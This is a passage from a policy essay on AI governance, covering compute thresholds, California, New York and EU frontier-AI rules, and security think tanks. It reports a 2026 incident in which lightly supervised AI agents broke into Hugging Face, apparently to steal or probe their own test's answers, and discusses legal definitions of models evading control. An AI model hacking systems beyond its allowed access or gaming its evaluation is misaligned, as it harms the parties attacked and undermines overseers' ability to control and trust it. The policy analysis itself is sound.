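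Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that can cover several football fields and need a large power supply. In 2023 there were only about 140 data centres of the largest kind, which draw over 100 megawatts. However, an owner might hide one underground. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal whether it is training a language model or storing photos.

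Computing power is excludable because two people cannot use the same capacity at once, and whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict an encryption method called RSA.

Compute can also be measured, because officials can count chips and look up their speeds. Its supply chain is concentrated. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC did about 90% of contract manufacturing for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors.

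Sastry and colleagues also want governments to regulate what people do with finished models, as they do with most products, but think this is not enough to guard against the worst harms. Someone who has stolen a trained model can run it on so few chips that officials may never find it, whereas training a frontier model is hard to hide.

### Seeing, steering and enforcing

The simplest use of compute governance is to see who trains what. Cloud companies rent out most of the chips that AI developers use, and they bill by the hour, so they already know which customers use the most. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could require these companies to check their large customers' identities and report heavy use. An international register could track each advanced chip from the factory through every sale. More ambitiously, chips could keep cryptographic logs that let a developer prove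 how much compute a training run used while keeping the rest of its work private. Much of the technology for this is still immature.

European officials currently rely on what developers declare. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three policy groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check these declarations, including those about compute.

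Governments can also decide who gets compute. They already do this by subsidising chip factories, giving academics time on public supercomputers and denying chips to rival countries through export controls. Sastry and colleagues also discuss directing compute to defensive and public-interest projects, spreading it more evenly within and between countries, changing the overall pace of AI progress, and pooling compute in one large joint project.

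A regulator could enforce limits by having chip makers restrict how chips connect, so that nobody could assemble a cluster big enough for a forbidden training run. Chips might also be built so that an authority could disable them remotely, or a risky run might need the consent of several parties to start.

The 19 authors differed widely over which of these ideas, if any, were desirable. In Sunstein's terms, they shared a general principle but disagreed about particular cases.

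### What a training run adds up to

Laws that refer to compute usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a developer used can estimate the total:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice, which is often low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days at 35% utilisation, and each chip can do 10^15 operations per second. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

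20,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than five times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about half the 10^26 threshold in American rules. The same cluster would cross the EU threshold on its seventeenth day and the American one after about 165 days. But if the developer reached 65% utilisation, the 90-day run would end just above 10^26. An estimate based only on chips and dates could therefore be wrong about whether a company had crossed a legal threshold.

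The European threshold is in force. The AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence of what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

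The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies, and Bengio also supported a revision, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. In April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

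Several American rules have used the 10^26 threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above it, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from the last days of Biden's term, used the same number, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. State law still uses the threshold, including the California frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026.

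### Market power, electricity and water

The AI Now Institute cares about compute mainly because of who owns it. In April 2023 it listed computing power as one of three advantages held by the largest technology companies, along with data and geopolitical standing. Later that year it published Vipra and Myers West's *Computational Power and AI* (2023), which treats compute as a question of market concentration. Myers West has since argued that anyone who wants to build AI at scale will depend on resources that a few firms hold, and that "there really isn't a path out of it" (quoted in AI Now Institute's *How Big Tech is co-opting the rising stars of artificial intelligence*). *Artificial Power*, which she co-wrote for the institute, argues that nobody can hold the industry accountable without confronting the power of these firms.

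Environmental researchers can use the same figures as a safety regulator. If each chip in the example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the cluster needs 28 megawatts. Over 90 days it would use about 60 gigawatt-hours, which is more electricity than 5,000 American homes use in a year. Sastry and colleagues mention that accurate reports of compute use would help people estimate AI's environmental costs. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors included those costs among the dangers they described in the paper that the pause letter cited.

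People who live near a data centre need other information. The effect on their water supply and electricity bills depends on the cooling system, the climate, the local grid and everything the site runs. A data centre running only small models may use as much power as one that trains a frontier model, but no compute threshold would apply to it.

Opposition to data centres now matters in national politics. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that, according to voter surveys, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterm elections partly because of concerns about AI and data centres. The summary combines these concerns, so it is hard to tell how many of those voters objected to data centres rather than to AI itself.

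Officials do not give all these purposes equal time. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and moved energy reporting down the list. Both measures cover the same industry and much of the same equipment, but they compete for the same officials' time.

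### Does a count of operations measure danger?

One of the best-known criticisms of thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. She found no justification for 10^25 or 10^26 in any policy that used them.

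Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the best scores on a public leaderboard rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters from her own lab, easily outperformed the much older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. A FLOP count also doesn't reflect what developers do to make a model safer, so two models with the same count get the same legal treatment even if only one has had safety training.

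Hooker also thought developers could evade the rules. The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. Some systems route each question to one of several specialised parts, and the rules didn't specify whether to count the computation used to train every part.

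She also made an argument familiar to people who study present harms. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more private data, but these problems already appear in models far below 10^25. No deployed model had reached 10^26 when she wrote, so the American rule directed scrutiny at future systems while people were already using flawed ones. She asked governments to explain which future risks justified assigning scarce technical staff to this work. She added that a single threshold may penalise multilingual models, which need extra compute for each language they cover. Cohere builds such models and so had an interest in the question, but any developer who tries to serve speakers of neglected languages also needs the extra compute.

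Her complaint that the thresholds cover almost nothing is now out of date, and the more pressing problem is covering too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. A regulator with enough staff to examine only ten would need another criterion for choosing them.

The main reply is that a threshold is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call it one tool among many and accept that it isn't sufficient. On this view, an easily calculated number identifies models that deserve a closer look, and tests of what they can do then inform the decision about further duties. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that frontier language models have consistently used the most training compute, even if some small models beat some large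 ones. That article dates from when GPT-4 was current, before developers made large gains by using more compute to run models.

Hooker's own remedy is fairly close to this defence. She proposed a threshold that adjusts each year to catch a set percentile of new models, combined with other measures of risk. A percentile would keep the workload manageable, but it would select the same share of models each year however many were dangerous.

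### Compute spent when a model runs

Developers can improve a model's answers after training by letting it reason for longer, or by having it write many answers and picking the best. Both methods use compute for inference, the running of a trained model, which a training compute threshold does not count. Toby Ord, who helped launch Giving What We Can, considers this a serious problem. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he argued that a model below the threshold might match one above it if its users devoted enough compute to inference. The gains have limits, since a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute may not make good use of most of it.

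Adding inference to the legal count is harder than it sounds. Training compute is a fixed fact about a model, but inference compute depends on how each customer uses it, so a developer might not know on release day whether the law applied. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a rough index that adds the logarithms of training and inference compute, with a weight on each:

index = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

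If the weights a and b are equal, a model trained on a tenth of the compute gets the same index when it uses ten times as much for inference. A legislature would still have to choose the weights and decide whose use to measure.

Methods that build on existing models with little compute cause similar problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs, and the small model may gain comparable abilities while staying under the training threshold. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the literature is converging on the view that training thresholds remain useful for a first screening but that inference needs separate rules. Heim and Koessler's view of thresholds as "one tool among many"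 is compatible with this, so the dispute is now mostly about what else a regulator needs.

The shift to inference makes compute a worse guide to which models are dangerous. But Sastry and colleagues estimate that inference for all users already takes many times more compute than training, so the shift makes compute more important to people who study electricity use. It also makes compute more important to people who study market power, if most customers rent chips for inference from the same few cloud companies.

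### Surveillance and concentrated control

Sastry and colleagues raised many of the civil-liberties objections to their own proposals. They asked how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse a chip register, and called naive monitoring of what chips compute "potentially disastrous" for privacy and human rights. A regulator's database of training runs would also attract spies.

Compute thresholds could require the state to watch what people do with their computers, even though defenders of thresholds count AI surveillance among the harms they want to prevent. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which Heim co-wrote, lists surveillance with disinformation, cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological weapons.

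Sastry and colleagues reply that governments should leave small-scale computing alone, impose controls in advance only for risks that justify them, review the controls periodically and give people procedural protection. They also point out that American businesses already have to report cash payments above $10,000. This is a good answer for bulk sales of advanced chips, which few individuals buy, but a weaker one for monitoring the content of computations, because the privacy-preserving tools are unfinished and a government might not wait for them.

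Compute rules could also give more power to the state and the largest firms. A government that can switch off chips can decide who may build AI, and if only a few companies have permission to train large models, that permission would be very valuable. Supporters can reply that a threshold exempts small developers, so the burden falls mostly on the largest firms, but a fixed threshold protects small developers less as ordinary training runs grow past it. Governments can also use compute policy to reduce concentration, for example by subsidising chips for universities, though much of that money would probably go to Nvidia and the large cloud companies.

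### Where the purposes conflict

| Purpose | What a regulator needs to measure | Whom it watches | Effect of having few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe | Compute behind each powerful model | Frontier developers, their cloud providers | Makes limits easier to enforce |
| Reducing market power | Who owns chips and cloud services, and on what terms others get them | Chip designers, cloud companies | Is the problem itself |
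| Limiting environmental harm | Electricity and water at each site, for all its work | Data-centre operators | Matters little for each site |

The clearest conflict is over competition. A register of chips is practical because so few companies make them, and competition authorities have looked for ways to bring in more. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute might be harder to govern if the supply chain changes. The conflict is less severe in chip manufacturing, where ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop and rivals are unlikely to appear soon. A government could therefore break up the cloud market and still register chips at the factory, but it would have many more cloud companies to supervise.

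Compute governance supports the erosion claim's premise that policy work makes people choose instruments, since researchers have to argue about a specific number of operations and who must report it. It only partly supports the premise that the same instruments serve both camps. Reporting is the best example of a shared instrument, since one form listing a data centre's chips, largest customers, electricity and water use could help a safety regulator, a competition authority and an environmental agency. But these agencies could want opposite things done with the same information. If the form showed that three companies held most of the chips, the safety regulator might see three convenient places to enforce a limit, while the competition authority might see a reason to break the companies up.

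## Frontier regulation: which harms the law counts

A compute threshold identifies the developers a government should watch. A law on frontier models also has to state which harms those developers must guard against, and people who agreed that a law was needed can disagree about which harms to include.

### The 2023 proposal

Much of the current legislation resembles *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, launching catastrophic cyberattacks,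 and escaping human control through deception.

The 24 authors came from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and several universities and think tanks. They included Brundage and Whittlestone, as well as Sara Hooker, who criticised compute thresholds a year later. Being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim in the paper.

The word "could" matters in their definition. They thought that the models then in use did not yet have such capabilities, but that regulators should assume the next generation might. Most rules at the time, existing or proposed, dealt with particular uses of AI, such as policing or running power stations. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why this would not be enough for frontier models:

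- A dangerous ability can appear without warning, even after release, when users find better ways to prompt a model or connect it to other software.
- Determined users keep finding ways around a developer's safeguards.
- Models spread quickly. Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it online. Training such a model costs millions, but running a copy is cheap, and a criminal with a copy will not be following the rules for banks or hospitals.

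They proposed three building blocks for regulation. Experts would develop safety standards, which governments could later make compulsory. Regulators would gain visibility into development through disclosure, audits and whistleblower protections. Governments would secure compliance, first through voluntary certification and later through licences or an authority that can fine companies.

The initial standards would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine them, base release decisions on the assessed risk, and monitor the models after release.

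Licences were the most contentious part. A deployment licence would work like approval for a new medicine, which a company cannot sell until it has passed tests. A development licence would apply earlier, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use unreleased models internally. It would resemble the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before anyone may fly them. Anderljung and colleagues wanted licences only for the highest-risk activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that regulation could strengthen the largest companies.

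They wrote that the risks of current systems "should be urgently addressed" and that frontier rules would complement this work. They thought the people writing the standards should include at least "AI ethics and safety experts", AI researchers, other academics and consumer representatives. Leaving the risks of current systems to other rules is reasonable if legislators also pass those rules.

### The word "frontier"

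Some critics objected to the term "frontier AI" itself. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for people to reject it. *The Next Frontier Model*, an essay on AI imagery, quotes her view that the term continues a colonial mindset. The essay compares the industry's images with nineteenth-century paintings that showed the American West as empty. Those paintings attracted settlers and concealed the killing and expulsion of the people who lived there. The essay argues that technical prowess similarly hides the labour and environmental damage behind AI.

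Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier made a similar argument in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024). They compare the race between AI companies with the competition among seventeenth-century states and corporations that carved up the globe. They write that Americans celebrated the frontier for about a century before generally acknowledging its disastrous consequences.

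Another complaint is that industry chose the term "frontier AI". Before the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Jack Stilgoe, who has long argued for responsible AI, wrote that OpenAI had coined the term and that the government had let industry set the agenda. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked him for a source. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) then traced the phrase to news reports from 2018, including one in China Daily, where it simply meant advanced research. Stilgoe was therefore wrong about the term's origin, but he had a point about influence. The sense of danger seems to come from the 2023 proposal, whose main authors included OpenAI staff, and the British government soon adopted almost the same definition as GovAI's summary of that paper.

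In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett, another of the 24 authors, acknowledges Helfrich's criticism but keeps the term. He defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which leaves danger out of the definition. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* defends the term as useful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but adds that AI governance should not be only about them.

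Helfrich may be right about what the word "frontier" suggests, but a new name would not change which harms a law covers. The EU's AI Act instead uses the term "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and its drafters still argued bitterly about discrimination.

### A broad report and a narrow law

California's law followed Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models. Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who leads Berkeley's computing college. Raji was one of the other contributors.

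Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025. It drew on AI research and on historical cases such as tobacco, where companies knew more about the dangers of their products than they told the public. It concluded from these cases that governments should require disclosure early, while they can still act on what they learn.

The report followed the *International AI Safety Report* in grouping risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. These categories combine harms that worry different camps. Biased output and loss of control both count as malfunctions, for example, and fraud and biological weapons both count as malicious use. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the report's near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. People can support any of these measures without ranking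 the harms.

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, amended his new bill, SB 53, within weeks to include the report's findings. One version also followed the report on third-party assessment. It called for annual audits, starting in 2030 to allow time to train enough auditors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law Newsom signed in September 2025 omits the audits and requires large developers only to describe how they use third parties.

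The law is also narrower than the report. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, opens with findings about protecting consumers and monitoring the effects of AI after release. But the law's main duties apply only to "catastrophic risk", and a risk must meet two tests to count as catastrophic.

One test is size. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The other is what the model does in that incident. It must do one of these things:

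- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law also excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere and from "lawful activity of the federal government". The definition therefore leaves out a federal agency's lawful use of a frontier model for surveillance or war, although researchers in the ethics camp have studied such uses for years.

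New York's RAISE Act copies this definition, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main duties are much the same in both laws. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

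The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. This is the closest either law comes to the licences of 2023, but the statement covers only ownership, addresses and contacts, and the company does not have to show that its models are safe.

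### Discrimination in the EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act defines systemic risk much more broadly, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on those models.

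Companies needed more detail than this, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The second draft, in December, divided the risks into a main list and a list of "additional risks for consideration", and put most fundamental-rights concerns on the second list.

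The third draft, in March 2025, also moved discrimination to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration", according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. The compulsory list now had four items: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The European Commission described the draft as more streamlined when it presented it. Of the draft's 18 commitments, 16 concerned safety and security and applied only to models with systemic risk.

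Civil society groups that had taken part in the drafting protested in a letter, which 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) reproduces. They warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had chosen to identify, and that a company could argue it did not have to tell businesses building on its model about a risk it had not selected. For example, a firm making hiring software might learn nothing about bias in the underlying model.

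The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had worked in three of the drafting groups, objected that the third draft was moving away from the spirit of the Act. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group that works with video, thought the changes weakened safeguards "to no clear purpose" and worried about people's ability to detect AI-generated material. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, responded to the draft by stressing that the Code was crucial for clarifying what providers of the most powerful models must do. The Act's lead negotiators also wrote to the Commission.

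Most of these groups work on rights, but their argument was legal and did not depend on which harms matter most. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), accused the drafters of reading the Act too narrowly by requiring risks to result directly from a model's high-impact capabilities. CDT argued that the Act explicitly counts effects on fundamental rights. The Act's Recital 110, which explains what legislators had in mind, mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

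The Act's text gives the drafters' reading some support, because it requires a risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hooker's point that much smaller models also produce toxic text and leak private data supports this reading too, since problems they share with larger models are hardly specific to the most capable ones.

CDT's argument is stronger overall. A legislature that wanted to exclude discrimination would not have given it as an example in the recital. A very capable model may also discriminate in new ways, such as by guessing a person's ethnicity or health from a few lines of text.

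The final Code, published in July 2025, gave the protesters part of what they wanted. Developers must always assess the same four risks. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, and the Code gives non-discrimination and public mental health as examples. A company therefore has to consider discrimination, but it decides for itself whether the risk from its model is systemic. If it decides the risk is not systemic, the commitments on testing and mitigating systemic risks do not apply to that risk.

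### Three cases

Suppose that several hundred employers use hiring software built on a frontier model, and that it wrongly rejects 60,000 women, each of whom loses $20,000 in pay. The total loss is $1.2 billion, above the threshold in the state laws. But lost pay probably isn't "damage to, or loss of, property", and rejections by hundreds of employers are hardly a single incident. Even if a judge read both terms broadly, the harm would not count, because discrimination isn't on the laws' list of conduct.

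The EU AI Act deals with biased hiring software in two places. It classes hiring software as "high-risk", with separate duties on testing, data and human oversight. The bias could also be a systemic risk if it comes from the underlying model and spreads to many employers, but the model's developer makes that judgement first.

Suppose a person dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, and the family blames the chatbot. One death is far below the threshold of 50. Sixty such deaths in a year would still be 60 separate incidents, and encouraging self-harm isn't on the list either.

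The state laws also count "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as a critical safety incident, with no minimum number of victims. Neither law defines loss of control, so a lawyer could argue that a chatbot was out of control if it failed to follow its developer's instructions for dealing with users in distress. That argument would fail if the chatbot had behaved as designed, which may be the more common problem.

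The EU rules are more useful here. Developers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents", which the Act defines to include a single death or serious harm to someone's health, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. The family would still have to establish that the chatbot contributed.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 comes closest to the harms the state laws describe. Apparently nobody was supervising OpenAI's agents closely enough to stop them. Wakefield (2026), in *Frontier Panic*, writes that the model was only trying to steal the answers to its own test. METR's investigators thought it was mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. The state laws cover both cyberattacks and evading control, whatever the motive.

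But there are no reports that anyone died or that the damage came near $1 billion. The definition covers foreseeable risks as well as actual harm, so the break-in should still affect what OpenAI does under California law. OpenAI's framework must address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the company must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks.

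It is less clear that OpenAI had to report the break-in itself. Three of the four types of critical safety incident require some actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to elicit that behaviour. The agents were being tested on hacking, not on whether they would deceive OpenAI, so this exception might not apply. Someone would still have to show that the agents had used deception, and a breach they made no effort to hide might not count.

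The table applies each definition to the three cases. It does not account for dates or territory, although New York's law was not yet in force in July 2026 and the EU's rules mainly cover models that companies have put on the European market. It also assumes that the models are above the compute thresholds.

| Case | Catastrophic risk (California, New York) | Critical safety incident (California, New York) | Systemic risk (AI Act) | Compulsory risks (EU Code) | Serious incident (AI Act) |
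|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring model | No | No | Possibly, if the bias spreads from the underlying model | No, but developers must consider it | Yes, if it breaks EU equality law |
| Chatbot and self-harm | No | Only if it counts as loss of control | Possibly, as a risk to public health | Probably not | Yes, if the chatbot contributed |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, if such attacks could do enough damage | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI | Yes | Yes, as cyber offence and loss of control | Possibly, if the harm to property was serious |

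### Where the division returns

The state definitions closely match the safety camp's concerns and offer little direct help to a researcher who studies discrimination. People from both camps could support the California report because it recommended ways to gather evidence and left open what the evidence would show. When legislators had to specify which findings create a duty, they chose one set of harms, and the statute reproduced the division between the camps. Reporting is a weaker example of a shared instrument than it looked, since New York and California ask for reports that leave out most of the harms the ethics camp studies.

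Such a line can be fair. California's and New York's legislators were writing rules for a few very large companies, and a definition that included every wrongful rejection would have overwhelmed the emergency officials who receive California's reports. Many consumer advocates also want separate rules. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that AI is not a single thing, so legislators should match each rule to an accurately described harm. On this view, a chatbot that talks to children needs different rules from an algorithm that sets prices. States are already working this way. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions as subjects of other state bills. New York's frontier law explicitly adds its duties to those under other laws, so a developer cannot use it to escape a discrimination claim.

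The objection to separate laws is that they do not pass at the same time. Once a state has passed a frontier law, its legislators may feel that they have dealt with AI, and people who wanted rules on hiring software then have to start again with a new bill and perhaps fewer allies.

Europe avoided that problem by putting both kinds of harm in one law. But the law's broad definition, like Sunstein's instruction to be "reasonable", left the choice to the experts who wrote the Code, so the argument resumed when they wrote it.

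But the AI Act covers both kinds of harm in one definition. Its serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Any one of these is enough, so a case of discrimination can qualify without causing a billion dollars in damage. The main gap is on the safety side, where an AI system's escape from its restrictions may not count as a serious incident if it does no damage.

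Procedural rules, such as California's register of auditors, can more easily avoid choosing which harms to count. But auditors can only check compliance with duties that legislatures have created, so these rules depend on other statutes for their content.

California's frontier law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year from January 2027 to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office may recommend any change to that state's law, including to its list of harms, in its annual reports from 2028.

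## National-security think tanks as a third group

Researchers who studied war before AI are also concerned about the harms that California and New York count. Many of them work at RAND, CSET, CNAS and CSIS, and the Institute for Progress publishes on the same subjects. These researchers usually start by asking what a rival state might do with AI and how the US government should respond.

### What sets security researchers apart

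Security researchers write about rivalry with China, military uses of AI, the spread of weapons, and protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. AGI has no agreed definition. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, uses the term for AI that equals or beats people at a fairly wide range of tasks and can improve itself with little human help.

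These think tanks use methods from defence planning. RAND runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which someone playing the National Security Advisor leads participants through an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes these exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises, involving 119 officials, analysts and other experts, about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.

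RAND also uses game theory. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between states as a series of games, then adds shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment, which can give rivals a reason to cooperate.

Safety researchers also study loss of control, but in a security exercise it is an emergency to manage. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise whose participants prioritized fast analysis of AI and cyber incidents, sturdier infrastructure, and a response plan written in advance. A government could do all of this without learning how to make an AI system's goals safer.

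The other think tanks mostly write about narrower subjects. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of a workshop on AI systems that do AI research. CNAS has analysed the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China and the copying of American models by Chinese companies. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 about the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Huawei and about the effects of chip controls.

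### RAND's rideout strategy

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns against an all-out race to AGI. If Washington and Beijing both believe that the first state to reach AGI will dominate permanently, each has a reason to act rashly when it thinks the other is close. In a RAND (2026) podcast, Mueller compared the competition to shooting rapids, where surviving is a large part of the aim and nobody fully controls the boat.

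In nuclear strategy, "rideout" meant being able to absorb an attack without having to fire back at once. In the 1950s each superpower feared a surprise attack that would destroy its weapons. By the late 1960s both had arsenals that could survive one, so leaders had more time to think in a crisis. David Frelinger, who started at RAND as a nuclear analyst, wants the United States to gain time in the same way during the transition to AGI.

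The strategy is mainly for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter the AI-enabled weapons that rivals may build. Frelinger and Mueller present it as a way to avoid disasters during the race, above all a war with China, and to keep the government's options open, rather than as a plan to win the race or slow it.

The nuclear comparison is imperfect because each superpower could count many of the other's missiles and bombers, whereas a government may know little about the models a foreign company uses internally, and those models change within months. American defences against Chinese AI weapons could also look to Beijing like preparations for an attack, which would give both sides less time to think. But the advice to stop assuming that the first to finish takes everything doesn't depend on the comparison.

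Both camps would probably also object to Mueller's claim that governments have only limited influence over the speed and direction of AI progress. The pause letter assumed that governments could impose a halt if the laboratories would not stop, and the ethics camp has long argued that companies choose what to build. If Mueller is right, there is less for either camp to regulate.

### The Institute for Progress on automated AI research

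In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) assessed the letter for the Institute for Progress. They found some evidence that companies are approaching full automation, but thought the case for serious risk rested more on qualitative arguments.

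They describe three risks. AI may help attackers faster than defenders can respond, especially in biology. Companies may lose control of models that improve faster than the means of monitoring them. One company may gain great economic or political power from models that nobody outside it can use. One of their historical examples of the last risk, which a researcher in the ethics camp could also have chosen, is the Dutch East India Company. It killed, enslaved or expelled most of the people of the Banda Islands to monopolise nutmeg.

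Fist and colleagues would turn "pacing" into a conditional plan. Officials would first decide which research activities are dangerous and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. One example of a threshold is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a major encryption method. Fist and colleagues do not think the automation achieved so far justifies carrying out such a plan.

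Their 23 recommendations are meant to be worth adopting even if the risks turn out to be small. Several resemble measures discussed above, such as safety incident reports, whistleblower protections and public descriptions of how companies manage risk. They think neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in, and they cite this as an argument for federal rules.

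They also want investment in ways to verify what a data centre is doing, so that rivals could check one another's promises. For example, a meter could record power use, since training tends to draw more power than running a finished model and to draw it in coordinated peaks. An inspector could also spot-check the computations by rerunning a small sample. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on such technology.

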